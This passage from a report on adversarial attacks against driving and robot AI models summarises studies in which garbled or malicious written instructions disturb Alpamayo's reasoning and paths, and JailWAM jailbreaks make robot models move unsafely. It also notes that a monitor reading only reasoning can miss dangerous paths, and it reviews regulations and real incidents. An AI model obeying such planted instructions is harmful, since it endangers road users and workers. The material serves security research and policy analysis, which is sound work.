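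Teymoorianfard and colleagues warn that the later training may make successful attacks more dangerous, but the evidence is thin. In a separate test, they tried up to 100 garbled texts on each of 195 recorded samples, without letting the car's movements affect the next image. Among samples where an attack changed the path, the collision rate rose by 5.8 percentage points for Alpamayo 1 and 10.7 for version 1.5. But the attack changed the path in only about 22 samples with version 1.5, so the larger rise represents two or three collisions. Across all 195 samples, version 1.5 had fewer additional collisions than Alpamayo 1.

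Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect on Alpamayo 1. Its average path error was 0.93 m with a neutral text and slightly lower with malicious ones, though meaningless spelling errors could still disturb its driving. In the CHAI results, by contrast, the model followed the attacker's written instructions.

Garbling often changed either the written reasoning or the path without changing the other much, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss a dangerous path. In some cases the garbling also made the reasoning at least twice as long, which delays the model's output. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that has a similar effect. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 m during every extra second of reasoning.

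An attacker could substantially change Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 83.6% of samples, but in only 42.8% after a simple program standardized the text and corrected misspelled words. The program works because driving instructions use a small vocabulary. It has no effect on correctly spelled text or altered images.

### World action models

Some newer robot models, called world action models, also predict how the scene will change, often as future video frames, and use these predictions to produce their movements. In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful typed instructions could make these models move unsafely.

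A language model wrote instructions describing dangerous movements. The researchers charted each resulting movement, and a small model trained on such charts estimated the risk. They then ran the riskiest candidates in a simulator, and human reviewers judged the results. The table gives the share of trials the reviewers judged unsafe for seven of the eight models. RoboTwin simulates two-armed handling tasks, and LIBERO simulates tabletop tasks.

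| Model | Type | Simulator | Ordinary instructions | JailWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | World action | RoboTwin | 1.6% | 84.2% |
| Light-WAM | World action | RoboTwin | 1.6% | 71.2% |
| Image-WAM | World action | RoboTwin | 1.1% | 70.2% |
| X-WAM | World action | RoboTwin | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| X-VLA | Vision-language-action | RoboTwin | 2.0% | 79.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | World action | LIBERO | 0.6% | 46.5% |
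| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | LIBERO | 0.8% | 5.0% |

"Unsafe" here covers collisions and wild swings, but also milder failures, in which an arm gets stuck or keeps repeating a movement. Every successful attack in LIBERO caused one of these milder failures. An arm that stops working can spoil a task without endangering anyone, so 84.2% isn't the chance that LingBot-VA will hit something.

Predicting the future scene neither caused nor prevented the weakness. X-VLA was almost as vulnerable as LingBot-VA without making such predictions, while X-WAM, which does make them, was much less vulnerable. The low figure for π0.5 may partly reflect the test, since the instructions used in LIBERO came from attacks on LingBot-VA in the other simulator.

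The risk estimates also show that a guard for these models has to keep checking while the robot moves, as limits on speed and distance do. In a test of 100 instructions, 23 led to unsafe behavior in the simulator, but a check before the robot moved caught only 17 of them. Most of the other six looked safe at first and became unsafe as the robot responded to what happened around it.

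## Rules for makers and the record outside the laboratory

Laws on vehicle and robot security mainly address intrusion into a machine's electronics. Putting a sticker on a stop sign or taping a note to a post involves no such intrusion, so it isn't obvious that makers have to defend against these attacks. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Covers an altered road sign? | Fixed adversarial test or pass mark? |
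|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | In force | Not named, but makers must assess "other relevant" risks | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Voluntary standard, 2021 | Not specifically | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Possibly, as an error of the AI | No |
| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | Voluntary standard, revised 2025 | No | No |
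| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Not for cars; arguably for signs that robots read | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; most others start in December 2027 | Not for cars; unclear for robots | No |
| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving) | Not yet in force | In principle, by comparison with a human driver | No |
| US federal rules | Only voluntary guidance on this point | Named in the guidance | No |

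### UN Regulation 155 and the standard behind it

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a vehicle type in countries that apply the regulation. According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the security company VicOne, it has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 7, 2024, and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 1, 2026. The United States does not apply the regulation.

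Approval has two steps. An authority first certifies the maker's system for managing cybersecurity, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. It then approves each vehicle type after checking the maker's risk assessment and testing a vehicle. In the assessment, the maker must consider about 30 kinds of threat listed in an annex, along with "any other relevant risk".

The annex does not list altered road signs. The closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the example given for the second is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The prescribed remedies are security controls on systems with remote access and measures against unauthorized access, neither of which would protect against a sticker on a sign. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, as a car does when it checks its camera against a map,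 but only as a remedy for tampering with the vehicle's data. It covers attacks on settings much more clearly, with a separate entry for falsified brake parameters, for example.

The phrase "any other relevant risk" could reasonably be read as either covering altered signs or leaving them out. An authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment isn't exhaustive, and after nine years of published attacks a maker would struggle to call the risk unknown. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any of those components.

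Makers must carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing before approval. The authority also tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high. The regulation doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many times to run them or what success rate is acceptable. If a maker rates altered signs as a low risk, they may go untested.

The maker's duties continue until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. It must report new attacks to the authority at least once a year and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". A duty like this could have mattered for the 2016 Teslas that misread a taped speed limit sign, a flaw Tesla declined to fix. It is unclear how firmly these duties bind makers. Documents indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, include a German request from May 2026 for guidance on the legal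 basis of duties that outlast production, and on what happens if the maker goes out of business.

The UK has proposed adding the companies that run automated vehicles to the regulation's threat list. Makers must already manage risks from their suppliers, but that duty doesn't cover robotaxi operators, which are their customers. An intruder in an operator's computers could send commands to its vehicles, such as one to shut down automated driving. The proposal would improve protection against such intrusions, but it would not address attacks that use signs.

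Many makers meet the regulation by following ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for identifying what an attacker could damage, estimating how hard the attack would be and choosing countermeasures. The regulation doesn't require the standard and cites it only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know.

In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao reviewed both documents along with the UN rule for automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles. Gao found significant gaps in how all four address attacks on a vehicle's perception. For example, the general threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 may not capture how unpredictable such attacks are.

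One of Gao's experiments also shows how hard it is to separate attacks from ordinary damage. Gao digitally placed two patches at random on each traffic sign in a set of 600 images, without designing the patches to fool the detector. About 20% of the detector's results were then wrong, and in 12% it missed the sign. A rule about reading damaged signs would cover both attacks and graffiti that has the same effect, while a rule that covers only cyberattacks would leave out the graffiti.

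### Standards for AI and for robots

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with unsafe behavior that results from errors or inadequate outputs of AI components in road vehicles. Misreading a stop sign because of a sticker is an inadequate output whoever put the sticker there, so a maker could handle it as a safety problem without deciding whether it is a cyberattack. But the maker sets its own targets and argues that it has met them, and no law requires it to follow the document.

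The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 for industrial robots includes cybersecurity requirements that apply only as far as security affects the robot's safety. These requirements suit the 2017 attacks on robot arms' settings but are a poor fit for a robot that obeys a note on a table, because the note reaches the model through a camera that is working normally.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, becomes binding on January 20, 2027, for robots and other machines but not for ordinary cars. Its section on "protection against corruption" requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional changes, and to ensure that connecting another device to the machine can't cause a dangerous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software. Bonaci's surgical robot, which accepted commands from any computer, would probably have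 failed these requirements.

A separate clause on control systems goes further, requiring them, where the risks warrant it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The clause doesn't require a break-in, so a notice that sends a warehouse robot into a closed area could fall under it, if authorities accept that the language model is part of the control system and that such notices are foreseeable. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, but it sets no adversarial test for these components or for control systems.

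The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network. That includes walking robots like Unitree's, but vehicles approved under the EU's type-approval rules are exempt. From December 11, 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must test their products' security regularly and supply security updates. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw. The act is written with software flaws in mind, and it is not yet clear whether a model's tendency to obey written signs counts as a "vulnerability" under it.

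### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the others, including the United States, and takes effect only through each country's own laws.

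Neither was binding as UN law in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on July 30, giving them six months to object. The regulation will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

Both versions require the maker to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The maker does this in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on this review and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

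The human benchmark works well for altered signs. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives through is less safe than that driver in that situation. The benchmark is less demanding when the sign is missing, since people may miss the junction too. But it applies to the system's overall safety, and an assessor will learn about stickers only if the maker's evidence includes them or the assessor asks.

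Work on the next version had begun by October. Japan proposed examining end-to-end driving models, and its paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions their lower dependence on detailed maps as an advantage. That lower dependence also removes a safeguard against hidden stop signs. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through makers' internal processes, which would avoid AI test procedures for individual products, such as an adversarial pass mark.

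In the United States, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards, and makers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The standards include little on how a car should respond to what it detects. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) gives the example of a proposed change to the brake standard. A driverless car would still have to stop within the required distance, but NHTSA treats whether it brakes when it should as a separate matter of driving performance.

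NHTSA has directly addressed altered signs in one document, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), which advises makers to consider road sign modification, camera blinding and interference with lidar. This voluntary advice is the clearest official mention of the problem. In July 2026 the agency began collecting comments for new guidance on automated driving. None of the 15 proposed chapter titles mentions cybersecurity or deliberate manipulation.

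A real pass mark may come from another project. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to define the driving skills an automated vehicle needs and to measure them with tests, and hopes to finish before the current presidential term ends. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants makers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Stopping at signs would be an obvious skill to test, and including worn, partly covered and deliberately altered signs would cost little.

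Congress was also considering the SELF DRIVE Act in mid-2026. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that the bill would require a written cybersecurity plan for handling attacks, intrusions and false control commands. Critics object that the bill wouldn't require companies to tell the public about intrusions.

### Missed stops with no attacker

The best-documented cases of driving software passing stop signs involve no attack. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, according to NHTSA's recall file. The cameras detected the signs, but Tesla had programmed the cars to roll through all-way stops when they detected no other traffic or pedestrians nearby and the roads had low speed limits. Tesla removed the feature with a software update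 and said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis that might drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a report that a Waymo vehicle drove around a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes and said five came after Waymo told it a software update had dealt with the problem. Claims Journal reports that Waymo later recalled thousands of vehicles for another fault, after some drove through construction zones at speed.

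A school bus's stop arm is a stop sign that appears only briefly, so no map can list it. Construction zones also change faster than most maps do. The camera and planner have to handle both without help from a map, and the recalls show that they sometimes failed even when nobody was attacking them.

These software faults reach every car in the fleet at once, whereas an altered sign affects only the cars that pass one junction and may fool only some of them. The faults are also easier to correct, because one update can fix the whole fleet, at least when the first update works.

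### What attackers have done so far

There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of someone using an altered sign, projected light or a written notice to make a vehicle run a stop sign on a public road, or of an intruder injuring a worker by changing an industrial robot's limits. The nearest industrial case is still the Triton malware of 2017.

People have interfered with self-driving cars in simpler ways. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which required no knowledge of the software. The cars stayed put until someone removed the cone.

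ABC News in Australia reported in October 2024 that hackers had seized control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities that May, shouting abuse at the owners through the speakers and, in one case, chasing a dog. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords that had been stolen elsewhere. Security researchers had shown months earlier that an intruder could also get around the PIN protecting the camera. The same kind of access to a humanoid robot would be more serious than access to a vacuum cleaner, which can't do much harm.

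These cases fit the pattern that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found that people who attack machine learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give adversarial defenses a low priority. One case study examined phishing websites, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. The pages that got past a commercial detector relied on tricks that require no mathematics, such as altering or obscuring the company's logo.

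The evidence that attackers favor simple tactics comes from online crime, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts with little effort and profit from a few. Someone at a roadside gets fewer attempts and usually has nothing to gain, which makes a laborious optimized pattern even less attractive. This also supports the argument that an attacker would just remove the sign. The written notice best fits the preference for simple tactics, since it takes only a pen and a guess at the wording. That preference is therefore no reason to dismiss every attack in the research literature.

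### What a lack of reports can show

Most cars on the road during the years of research on sticker attacks did not brake for stop signs by themselves, so the absence of real-world cases from those years is weak evidence about cars that do. The number of real targets has grown only recently, with robotaxis and more capable driver assistance.

Reporting rules also miss most failures. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and NHTSA (2026) describes recent changes that made reporting less burdensome. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction causes no crash, so the rule doesn't cover it. Suppose an altered sign made one car in ten drive through, and one in 100 of those cars crashed. On average, 1,000 cars would reach the sign and 100 would run it for each crash.

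An investigator would still have to connect the crash to the sign. Gao cites 419 crash reports that carmakers had filed by January 2023, 156 of them for fully automated vehicles, but the count doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with the road. The investigator would need the camera images from the approach, and preferably the sign itself before someone cleaned or replaced it. An attack with a projector or an infrared lamp would leave no trace on the sign.

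The Waymo case offers better evidence because Austin's school buses, unlike ordinary stop signs, have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The district could therefore count the violations itself and show that they continued after the update.

A lack of reports is evidence against frequent, harmful attacks. Many crashes at junctions with altered signs would be hard to overlook, particularly if they involved robotaxis, which record their surroundings and whose operators examine unusual events. But a lack of reports can't rule out occasional, failed or unrecognized attacks.

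### Telling the makers

By convention, researchers who find a flaw in a controller tell the maker, allow time for a fix and then publish. ABB fixed or mitigated the flaws in its robots before publication, but Universal Robots did not.

This routine works less well for a misread sign. No single line of code causes the error, and a repair may require retraining the model or adding hardware such as an infrared filter. The maker may not accept that there is a flaw, as happened with Mobileye and the taped speed limit sign.

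Researchers have also limited what they publish. For example, the group that tested four production cars did not disclose which result came from which car. Withholding this information keeps attackers from picking the weakest model, but it also keeps buyers from avoiding that model and other researchers from checking whether the maker has since improved it.

The new European rules turn part of this practice into law. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to have a policy for receiving and handling reports of flaws. Their 24-hour warnings about active attacks already go to the authorities, as do the unpublished yearly reports under UN Regulation 155. Regulators may therefore learn of a real attack well before the public does.
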